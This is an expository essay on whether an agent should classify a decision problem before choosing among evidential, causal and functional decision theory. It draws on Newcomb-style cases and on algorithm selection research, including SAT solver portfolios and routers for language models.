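# Choosing a decision procedure by first classifying the situation

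## The proposal and the decision theories it would choose between

A decision procedure is a method for choosing an act in a decision problem. Philosophers and economists who study rational choice have mostly looked for one procedure, or one theory behind it, that is right for every problem. An agent could instead keep several procedures, recognise what kind of problem it faces, and use the procedure that suits it. A doctor does roughly this when following a fixed protocol in an emergency but weighing the options at length for a chronic complaint.

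The proposed selector has three parts: a classifier that assigns the problem to a type, a portfolio of the procedures available to the agent, and a rule that links each type to one of those procedures.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) mention the idea in passing in *Functional Decision Theory*. They observe that each of the two standard theories does better than the other in some well-known problems, so a person could in principle beat both by "judiciously switching between them". They intend this as a criticism of the two theories, but taken as advice it raises three questions: whether a selector can do better than every single procedure used throughout, whether other people can exploit it, for instance by disguising one kind of problem as another, and how to choose the selector, given that choosing it is itself a decision.

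### Problems, procedures and theories

A decision problem consists of the available acts, the possible states of the world, the value of each act in each state, and any links between acts and states. The links are easy to overlook. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He lists the acts, states and values correctly but leaves out that studying raises his chance of passing.

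A decision theory is a general account of which acts are rational, which is different from a procedure for choosing acts, even when the two share a name. MacAskill explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. Philosophers call such a standard a criterion of rightness. On MacAskill's reading, the two older theories are criteria of rightness for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime, so it is odd to treat them all as rivals.

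This is a fair objection to a paper about rationality, but it does little to weaken the idea of a selector. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can also read a decision theory's formula as instructions for a person or machine to follow. A selector needs the theories only as instructions, so its designer doesn't need a view about which is true. MacAskill adds that nobody actually runs any of them, because the calculations are far too long, and that people rely on rough heuristics instead. A realistic portfolio would include many such heuristics. The named theories are still a good place to start, because philosophers have worked out what each one implies in the same handful of problems.

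### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are still the most influential schools, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). Under both, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The two theories differ in which probabilities they use.

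Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, writes them in a form that isolates the disagreement. Let k be a dependency hypothesis, meaning a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. Let C be the agent's confidence in a proposition, and u(a, k) the value of doing a if k is true. Summing over all the hypotheses, an EDT agent maximises

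V(a) = Σ C(k | a) · u(a, k)

while a CDT agent maximises

U(a) = Σ C(k) · u(a, k).

The two sums differ in the first factor. EDT uses C(k | a), the agent's confidence in k given that it does a, so an EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about what sort of world it is in. A CDT agent uses its unconditional confidence in k and counts only what the act would bring about. The two sums are usually equal. They are equal for the student because choosing to study gives him no new evidence about how passing depends on studying.

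The theories also differ in how much an agent has to know. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that one can estimate the quantities for EDT by recording what similar agents in the same problem saw, did and got. Such observation is not enough for CDT, which requires the agent to know what would happen if something intervened to change the act.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if we imagine one correctly showing a sum other than 7336, we should imagine the other showing that sum too. Similarly, when an FDT agent imagines deciding differently,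 it also imagines a different result wherever someone else has run, or accurately modelled, the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence, and it requires more than correlation.

A function's output is a mathematical fact, so an agent using FDT has to imagine something logically impossible when it considers any other output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what else would change with the output, and call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that by the ordinary rules of mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The FDT verdicts below therefore rest on dependencies that Yudkowsky and Soares specified by hand. That seems tolerable in simple cases, but it means that nobody can yet give an agent FDT as a finished procedure.

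### Three test cases

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, is the case where EDT and CDT disagree most sharply. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone.

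Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the sums for EDT:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher value when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, or when R is greater than 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At 99% accuracy, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

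These sums hold only if the agent has no private information that bears on the forecast. Neal discusses a contestant whom the predictor has asked only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so EDT also favours taking both.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. Let p be the agent's confidence that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and because the choice cannot change p, taking both is worth $1,000 more. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so a CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

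An FDT agent takes one box because the forecast came from a model of its own decision function. MacAskill points out that a predictor could instead beat chance using nationality alone, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. In that case, he says, the most natural reading of FDT has the agent take both boxes.

EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper showed in 1978 that these are the numbers of Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. An EDT agent takes smoking as evidence of the lesion and abstains. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining would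 not prevent the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because a lesion does not model anyone's decisions.

EDT has a well-known reply, called the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no more. But a version of EDT that uses this defence to smoke will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it loses the advantage it had there. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the smoking case is confused, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about.

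They replace the smoking story with a cleaner case. An agent has heard a rumour that their house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A truthful predictor writes to say that it sent the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the agent will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house is infested and the agent will not pay. Once the agent has the letter, paying proves that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents keep their money because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Self-knowledge does not help EDT here, so the claim that CDT sometimes does better does not have to depend on the smoking story.

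Both older theories fail on Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take the agent to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

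Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would gain it nothing, and an EDT agent refuses because it is already certain that it has arrived and would only lose $1,000. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays because the driver's judgement depended on what the agent's decision function would output in the city. If the driver is equally good at spotting truth and lies, the average loss is $10,990 for an agent that will pay and $990,000 for one that will not.

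The verdict on EDT here is a little less certain than the one on CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the hitchhiker as equivalent to a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent, and they hold that an EDT agent who sees the million will take both. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), which models such problems in a formal language for probability, concludes that EDT takes only one box even there. The result depends largely on how the agent treats what it has already seen, and an EDT agent that simply updates on having reached the city still fails.

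### What switching gains and where it fails

The table gives the three cases as FDT's authors judge them. Dollars stand for utility, and the averages assume 99% accuracy.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box: $990,000 | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Abstains: forgoes $1,000 | Smokes: gains $1,000 | Smokes: gains $1,000 |
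| Parfit's hitchhiker | Does not pay: loses $990,000 | Does not pay: loses $990,000 | Pays: loses $10,990 |

Causal decision theorists dispute the Newcomb row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be sensible, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake at the time of the choice. Neal defends taking both boxes against any predictor that relies on statistical patterns, but not against one that simulates the agent's thoughts. In that case the agent might be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box, so CDT itself favours taking one box. There is also a dispute about what "doing better" means, since, as Schwarz notes, anyone actually facing a full transparent box gets more by taking both.

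A convinced causalist thinks CDT is already right about Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem, and so sees no reason to switch. The argument for a selector depends on scoring by average utility over repeated encounters, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A causalist might accept that score for procedures but not for acts, much as a chess player can follow a rule of thumb without thinking that it defines winning.

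On that scoring, a selector with only EDT and CDT gets the better result in the first two rows by sending Newcomb's problem to EDT and the smoking lesion to CDT. The predictor has to forecast what the whole selector will do, but if the classifier is reliable, that is no harder than forecasting EDT. The split is not arbitrary, because a CDT agent would itself treat the two problems differently if it could commit in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box and one to abstain from smoking. The agent would accept the first, because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second, because abstaining would not improve its health.

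The gain is smaller than it appears from the table, though. CDT gives up $979,000 in each Newcomb problem, while EDT gives up only $1,000 in each lesion case. EDT is therefore the better single procedure unless lesion cases outnumber Newcomb problems by more than 979 to one, and a perfect selector beats the better single procedure by less than $1,000 per problem in any mixture of the two. If the two kinds are equally common, a classifier that mistakes more than about one in 979 Newcomb problems for a lesion case leaves the agent worse off than using EDT throughout, provided the predictor foresees the mistake. These figures all depend on the stakes philosophers happened to choose.

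Some philosophers have arrived at a kind of switching in a different way. Spencer is convinced that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but still thinks CDT fails in other cases. In one of them, an envelope holds $40 and two opaque boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put all $100 in box B if it predicted the agent would choose box A, all $100 in box A if it predicted box B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. Whatever the agent believes, the CDT values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet anyone who picks a box can expect to find it empty. EDT recommends the envelope, and Spencer agrees that it is the rational choice.

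Spencer's answer is a rule that assigns to each decision problem the quantity an agent should maximise there. The agent should maximise CDT's quantity whenever some act that CDT ranks best remains best on the supposition that the agent will choose it, and a different quantity otherwise. This is close to a selector, except that Spencer offers it as an account of what makes acts rational. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, also keeps both theories, but his view is less useful to an agent who has to choose. He argues that rational permissibility is an indeterminate notion and that EDT and CDT are two ways of making it precise, so he does not assign each theory its own set of problems.

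A selector that holds only EDT and CDT cannot solve the hitchhiker case. Even if the classifier identifies the problem perfectly, both theories refuse to pay once the agent is in the city, so the driver usually leaves the agent in the desert. An agent that could choose a whole policy before meeting the driver would choose one that pays, but it would then have to follow something other than EDT or CDT at the moment of payment. Adding FDT to the portfolio would also solve the case, if someone could specify FDT well enough to run. But according to its authors, FDT matches or beats both of the others in all three rows, so an agent that had it would have no reason to switch among these cases. They do not claim that FDT does as well in every case. For example, an FDT agent would get nothing from a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

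## How algorithm selection works in computer science

Decision theorists don't agree on any one procedure as best for every problem, and computer scientists are in a similar position with algorithms. On many hard computing tasks, a program finishes in seconds on some inputs but runs for hours on others that a different program would solve quickly. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how to choose a program for each input. They have also measured how much this helps.

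### Rice's model

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) set out the model that most later work follows. The paper first appeared as a Purdue University technical report, and most researchers cite the version published in 1976.

The model starts with a problem space, which contains every input that might come up. Let x be one of them. The user measures some features of x, written f(x), such as its size. A selection mapping S takes these features and returns an algorithm A from the algorithm space, so A = S(f(x)). Running A on x gives a performance p(A, x). This may consist of several numbers, such as running time and accuracy, in which case a last step combines them into one score. The aim is to find the S with the best average score over the problems that actually turn up:

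choose S to maximise E[p(S(f(x)), x)]

Here E stands for the average over x, weighted by how often each problem occurs.

In Rice's simplest version, the selector S works directly on the problem x, and features are only a refinement. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, regards them as the addition that often makes the method feasible, because nobody can list the best algorithm for every possible input. But features also limit S, because it must choose the same algorithm for any two problems with the same features, even when different algorithms suit them. Rice called the choice of features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the subject.

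An agent that chooses among decision procedures fits this model. Its decision problems form the problem space, its portfolio of procedures is the algorithm space, and its classifier and rule together make up S. Sorting problems into a few types and giving each type one procedure matches a more modest goal that Rice also listed, finding one algorithm for each subclass of problems while losing as little as possible compared with choosing freely for each problem. Modest goals are sensible because no program can solve algorithm selection in every case. Kotthoff cites a 2003 proof by Guo that the general problem is undecidable. In practice, researchers look for a mapping that works well on problems like the ones they have already seen.

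### The most that selection can gain

Suppose that higher scores are better. The single best procedure is the portfolio member with the highest average over all the problems in question:

single best procedure = max over A of E[p(A, x)]

The perfect selector is an imaginary one that always uses the member that does best on the problem at hand:

perfect selector = E[max over A of p(A, x)]

A perfect selector uses the best procedure in its portfolio for each problem, while the single best procedure is the one with the best average across all problems. No selector with the same portfolio can beat the perfect selector's average, and an agent can match the single best procedure's average without classifying anything, just by always using that procedure. The gap between the two averages is therefore the most that selection can gain. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues,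 2018) describes the usual way of grading a selector, which is by the fraction of this gap that it closes. The fraction is negative if the selector does worse than the single best procedure.

The gap is zero if one member dominates the rest, and wide if each member does badly where another does well. For EDT and CDT the gap was narrow because the smoking lesion problem, where CDT does better, has low stakes.

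### What selectors have achieved

The best-known figures come from propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of values to its true-or-false variables. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, 35 solvers attempted 300 formulas. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best solver, Lingeling, solved 77% of them, or about 231. Using the best solver for each formula would have solved 92%, or about 276, so selection could have added at most about 45 formulas.

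No selector reached the 92%. Since 2013, the competition had excluded solvers that explicitly combine more than two algorithms. The rule followed a backlash against selectors, which had won so much that developers of new standalone solvers struggled to get attention.

The most prominent of these selectors was SATzilla, which dominated the competition for years, according to a later version of the same survey (Kotthoff, 2014). Its designers first ran every solver in the portfolio on a sample of formulas and recorded the running times. They also computed features of each formula. Features of this kind include simple counts, such as the number of variables, and probing features, which come from running a solver briefly and seeing how far it gets.

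For each solver, the designers then fitted a model that predicts running time from the features. They used ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that keeps the weights small. In the simplest linear form, the prediction for solver A is

w(A) · f(x)

which means multiplying each feature by a weight learned for A and adding up the results. Given a new formula, the system computes the features, predicts a time for every solver and runs the one with the shortest prediction. SATzilla's designers had tried more elaborate models, but found that the predictions didn't improve enough to justify the extra computation.

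Selection has to be quick because there is no point in spending longer on choosing a solver than the solver would need. SATzilla therefore runs a reasonable all-round solver for a short fixed time before it analyses the formula, and this solves many easy formulas without any analysis. People do much the same when they settle small decisions by habit.

A selector that commits to one solver cannot recover from a bad choice. Some systems avoid this by giving several solvers a slice of time each, or by running all of them in parallel and stopping when one finishes. With enough processors, a parallel run comes close to the perfect selector's speed, though it uses many times the computing power. Someone making a decision can rarely do this. An agent facing Newcomb's problem can work out what both EDT and CDT recommend, but it can act on only one of them, and finishing one calculation first doesn't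 show that its recommendation is right.

Selectors vary widely in how much of the gap they close. Kerschke and colleagues, citing work from 2015, report that the best selectors close between 25% and 96% of it on combinatorial problems such as SAT. They expect large gains where the algorithms complement one another and where features that are quick to compute carry enough information to tell the problems apart. SAT meets both conditions.

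Much recent work applies the method to language models. A router reads each question and sends it to the model predicted to answer it best. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods under common conditions. With 20 small models, the best single model averaged 68.0% accuracy, the best router 71.9% and the perfect selector 91.6%, so the router closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and the perfect selector. With 13 leading models from 2025, the figures were 66.0%, 68.6% and 85.7%, or about 13% of the gap. Several routers, including a commercial one, did worse than the best single model. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found the leaders almost tied. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the perfect selector. Ten times more training data, combined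 with a larger text encoder and fine-tuning, added only 1.24 points on average.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and little about which model will get a particular question right. They suggest letting a model begin its answer and using the partial attempt as a feature, which is similar to the probing that SAT researchers already do.

Some of the gap may also be impossible to close. Suppose two solvers each succeed on half of all problems, independently and at random. The single best procedure scores 50%. A perfect selector, which chooses after seeing the results, scores 75%, because at least one solver succeeds three times in four. No feature of a problem predicts which solver will succeed, so a selector that must choose beforehand cannot close any of the 25-point gap. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) accordingly separates the gain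 that a pool of models offers in principle from the gain that can be established for a family of routers.

The evidence on how much luck matters is mixed. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compared models that differed only in light additional training. Chance alone reproduced much of the estimated gap between them, and no selection rule clearly beat using one model throughout. Models with stronger training on different data did develop real specialities. But when Lu and colleagues sampled each answer ten times and scored the majority result, about 93% of their gap remained. Luck probably matters most when the models in a portfolio are nearly alike.

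Routing research has also directly tested sorting problems into a few types. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The best single model failed on 29 questions that at least one other model answered correctly. Assigning one fixed model to each type recovered 21 of those 29, and splitting the types by language recovered two more. This is encouraging for a simple selector, but Lee chose and scored the models on the same questions, which inflates the result. The questions were also already labelled by type, whereas an agent would have to identify the type itself and would sometimes be wrong.

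### When selection pays

How accurate the classifier must be depends on how much worse the wrong procedure performs. In a simple case, a portfolio has two procedures, A and B, and there are two types of problem. Type X makes up a share q of all problems, and A outperforms B on these by g on average. Type Y makes up the remaining 1 − q, and B outperforms A on these by h on average. The selector uses A for problems the classifier labels X and B for those it labels Y. The classifier mislabels a fraction a of the X problems and a fraction b of the Y problems, and each classification reduces performance by c.

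True type and label can combine in four ways. The last two columns show the selector's gain or loss against each fixed procedure, not counting the effort of classifying.

| True type | Label | Share of problems | Against always A | Against always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | q(1 − a) | 0 | +g |
| X | Y | qa | −g | 0 |
| Y | Y | (1 − q)(1 − b) | +h | 0 |
| Y | X | (1 − q)b | 0 | −h |

Multiplying each gain or loss by its share and subtracting c gives the selector's average advantage. The selector beats always using A if

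(1 − q)(1 − b)h > qag + c

and beats always using B if

q(1 − a)g > (1 − q)bh + c

A selector is worth having only if it meets both conditions. In practice, this means it has to beat the single best procedure, because a selector that beats the better of the two also beats the other. A is the better procedure when qg is greater than (1 − q)h.

Suppose that 90% of problems are of type X (q = 0.9), with g = 10 and h = 20. The classifier is wrong 10% of the time on both types, and using it reduces the result by 0.5 per problem. A is the best single procedure, since qg is 9 and (1 − q)h is only 2. The selector meets the condition for beating A, because it gains 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 per problem by correctly switching to B and loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 = 1.4 through wrong switches and the classifier's overhead. Its advantage over A is therefore 0.4 per problem, whereas a perfect classifier with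 no overhead would gain 2. Its advantage over B is much larger, at 8.1 − 0.7 = 7.4 per problem.

If the classifier mislabels 20% of the X problems, the left side is still 1.8 but the right side rises to 2.3, so the agent would do better to use A every time. With the other numbers unchanged, the selector is no longer worth using once a exceeds about 14%.

Because X problems are much more common than Y problems, even a low error rate a makes many of the Y labels wrong. When a is 10%, half of the problems labelled Y are really X, but selection is still worthwhile because B gains twice as much on a true Y as it loses on an X. When a is 20%, two thirds of the Y labels are wrong, so the gains and losses cancel exactly and selection leaves the agent 0.5 worse off.

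Overall accuracy is thus a poor measure of how useful a classifier is. The classifier in the first example is right 90% of the time, but so is one that labels everything X. A selector built on the second classifier would always use A and still incur the overhead of classification. Some SAT researchers therefore train classifiers to minimise the running time lost to mistakes rather than the number of mistakes.

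The condition is approximate because it assumes that mislabelled problems have the same average stakes as the rest. Mistakes do less harm than the formula implies if most of them fall on borderline problems, where A and B do about equally well, and more harm if they fall on the problems with the highest stakes. An agent may also have only a rough idea of q, g and h, especially for types it rarely meets. When the margin is as small as 0.4, modest errors in these estimates could reverse the answer.

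### The cost of a large portfolio

Adding procedures to a portfolio to handle unfamiliar problems can make a real selector worse. Such a selector relies on estimates of how well each procedure will do, and the more estimates it uses, the greater the chance that one is much too high. The selector then picks that procedure because of the error. A perfect selector never gets worse when the portfolio grows, since it can ignore the additions.

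Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, worked out how serious this is. They studied how far a selector's average score on its training problems can differ from its expected score on new problems from the same source. With performance scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference is at most about

√((d + κ log t) / N)

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. N is the number of training problems and κ (kappa) is the size of the portfolio. The complexity of the sorting rule is d, and t limits how many times performance on a single problem can change as one varies the algorithm's settings. If κ is the largest term, doubling the portfolio means that the agent needs about twice as many training problems for the same reliability.

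They also proved that the difference can be this large in the worst case, even when the sorting rule is trivial. In their construction, problems are numbers between 0 and 1, algorithms are also numbers, and an algorithm succeeds on any problem no larger than itself. The designer divides the problems into κ fixed, equal intervals and picks an algorithm for each interval, either its upper end or its midpoint. For a problem at the upper end of an interval, the first choice succeeds and the second fails. The designer can therefore produce any pattern of successes and failures on κ such problems by varying the choices, and a selector with that much freedom can match its training results by accident.

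This applies to an agent that sorts decision problems into types. Even if the types are fixed and the agent never mislabels a problem, it must learn which procedure suits each type, and that requires enough experience of every type. Someone who has met only two or three problems of a type has little basis for giving that type its own procedure.

Balcan and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with CPLEX, a commercial program for optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. They treated different values of one CPLEX setting as different algorithms. With 200,000 training problems, results on new problems kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten values, though they fell further behind the training results. With 1,000 or fewer training problems and portfolios of up to 20 values, adding values eventually made results on new problems worse.

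The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every large portfolio will do badly. It does suggest that a new member needs a justification beyond a high average score. Kotthoff cites a 2012 analysis by Xu and colleagues, who found that the solvers contributing most to a portfolio were those with distinctive techniques, rather than those with the best overall results. Li and colleagues found that adding language models to a pool brought diminishing returns, and that a well-chosen small pool could offer more than a larger random one. A second version of EDT that differs from the first only in rare cases would add little to what a perfect selector could achieve, but it would give a real selector another way to choose wrongly.

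### Performance that does not depend on the selector

All these results assume that p(A, x) is fixed, whatever the selector does. That is reasonable for a SAT solver, which takes the same time on a given formula no matter how the solver was chosen. Bischl and colleagues built their benchmark library on this assumption. The library stores the performance of every algorithm on every problem, so researchers can test a new selector by looking up results instead of running the solvers. Lu and colleagues make the same assumption when they note that the perfect selector's accuracy depends only on the questions and the pool of models.

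The break-even condition also requires such a table, because g and h are differences between its entries. In Newcomb's problem, nobody can fill in the table without specifying the selector, because the payoff from using EDT depends on whether the predictor expected the selector to choose EDT.

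## What the agent must recognise, and whether recognising it is already deciding

Anyone can count the variables in a SAT formula, but the features that determine which decision theory to use are harder to observe. Payoffs are not enough, because Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have the same payoffs, yet the selector described earlier assigns them to different theories. The problems differ in why the act and the state are correlated. In Newcomb's problem someone has predicted the choice, while in the smoking lesion problem a lesion influences it.

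### Payoffs, causes and points of intervention

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has proposed a classification based on this difference. He sorts Newcomb-like problems by their payoff table, which gives the value of each combination of act and state, and by the causal structure that makes acts and states correlate. He sorts decision theories by their relevant points of intervention, which are the places in the causal structure where we imagine making a change from outside. In CDT the relevant point is the act itself, and in FDT it is further back, at the function that produces the act. A theory can also have several relevant points.

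In a selector, the classifier can sort situations by their causal structure, and the points of intervention explain why the procedures in the portfolio recommend different actions.

The boundaries between problems are disputed. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) separates cases where the predictor genuinely forecasts the decision from cases where she makes her forecast come true by interfering with the decision. The paper groups common causes, such as a gene that influences the choice, with the interference cases. It concludes that causal and evidential theories, once properly qualified, disagree only about genuine forecasts. If that is right, a selector gains nothing by treating the smoking lesion as a separate type.

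### Newcomb's problem as a graph

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds nodes for the mechanisms behind those quantities, including the agent's decision rule, which determines its act. In Newcomb's problem the arrows form two chains, which start at the same rule and end at the same payoff:

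decision rule → act → payoff

decision rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

The act and the prediction match because both depend on the rule. The act does not cause the prediction, because the predictor has finished before the agent acts.

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent initially thinks its rule is equally likely to be taking one box or taking both. An EDT agent conditions on its act, so when it supposes that it takes one box, it can infer its rule and therefore what the prediction probably was. As before, it values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which removes the arrow from the rule to the act. The act then carries no information about the rule, so the agent stays 50% confident that the opaque box is full. It values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which affects both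 chains, and it gets the same figures as the EDT agent.

All three calculations use the same graph, so a classifier could draw it without having chosen a theory. It could then look for a path from the rule to the payoff that avoids the act. If there is no such path, changing the rule affects the payoff only by changing the act, and it doesn't matter which of the two the agent imagines changing.

The classifier should also check what the agent sees before it acts. If both boxes are transparent, the graph gains an arrow from the prediction to the act. An EDT agent conditions on the prediction it has seen, so its act gives it no further evidence about the money, and it takes both boxes. An *updateless* agent instead chooses the rule it would want to follow and does not condition on its observations. Even CDT gives a different verdict when it is made updateless, as the table shows.

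| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

In the last column, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The graph is in dispute because it depends on what changing the agent's rule means. If it means changing how the code compiles on one machine, the other program's rule stays the same, and the shared code is only a common cause. If it means changing what the code compiles to everywhere, the other program's rule changes too. The paper draws both graphs, attributing the first, physical one to causal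 decision theorists and the second, logical one to functional decision theorists. An agent choosing its rule will defect under the physical graph and cooperate under the logical one, so the choice of graph largely settles whether it cooperates.

Experiments can settle some of these structural questions. One could assign acts to people at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee, and check whether the contents of the box follow the assigned act. Another experiment could assign decision rules at random before the predictor examines anyone. If the graph above is right, the assigned rule would strongly affect the contents of the box, but the assigned act would not affect them. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the logical link between twins.

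Price (2011) raises a more general doubt in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He starts from Newcomb problems and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation, the view that causal claims depend partly on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. If he is right, even the claim that there is no causal arrow from act to prediction depends partly on that standpoint.

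### What the agent knows and what else it could do

Two problems can have the same graph and payoff table but need different treatment because the agent knows more in one than in the other. Neal shows this with a predictor that uses only statistics. It sorts people into groups by traits such as height, birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and knows from past trials how often each group takes one box.

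In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a large group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 55% do. Forecasting the more common choice in each group would be right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group, which makes it right about 77% of each. With the usual prizes, people would win the following amounts on average.

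| Group | Chance that the opaque box is full | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

An EDT agent that knows only the 77% accuracy uses the bottom row and takes one box. If it also knows its group and how the predictor treats that group, it uses one of the upper rows and takes both boxes, like the philosophy student described earlier. The decision procedures then agree, so a selector has nothing to choose between. A classifier that looks only for a reliable predictor would miss this.

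The classifier must also look at all the available acts together. In Spencer's Semi-Frustrater case, one of two boxes, white or black, holds $100, and the agent gets the contents of whichever box it points to. Pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box the agent won't choose. Its predictions are 90% reliable when the agent points with its right hand, but only 50% reliable when it points with its left. Pointing with the right hand therefore brings $15 on average and pointing with the left brings $50, and Spencer thinks the agent should use its left hand.

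Now suppose the agent may point only to the white box. Pointing with the right hand earns exactly $5 more than pointing with the left, whether or not the money is there. Spencer now thinks the agent should use its right hand, so removing the other box has reversed his verdict on which hand to use for the white one. Anyone who shares both judgements has to reject EDT, CDT and every other theory that ranks two acts without regard to what other acts are available.

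Strange problems don't always need a type of their own. *Decision and foreknowledge* considers agents who know something about the future because the future event caused them to know it. Many philosophers have thought such cases pose a special threat to CDT. The paper argues that some of them are not problems at all and that the others are familiar problems in a new form.

### Keeping one theory and changing the model

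An agent could use one decision theory for every problem and represent all the differences between problems in its model of the world. Neal argues in detail for doing this with CDT, which he says gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once one specifies how the predictor works.

The table shows why Neal takes both boxes against the statistical predictor. Two-boxers win $1,000 more in each group. One-boxers have the higher overall average because nearly three quarters of them belong to the small group, compared with about a tenth of two-boxers, but taking one box does not move anyone into that group.

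Such a predictor also seems feasible. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65% of them took one box. No such program existed, but the experimenters later found that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it.

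Evidentialists can reply that the agent doesn't know which group it is in. Nothing it knows distinguishes it from the other people who face the choice, so it can use only the bottom row, where one-boxers win more than three times as much as two-boxers. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who point out that taking one box "has a better average return". *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) turns this kind of complaint into a short play in which only experts in causal decision theory keep giving themselves electric shocks.

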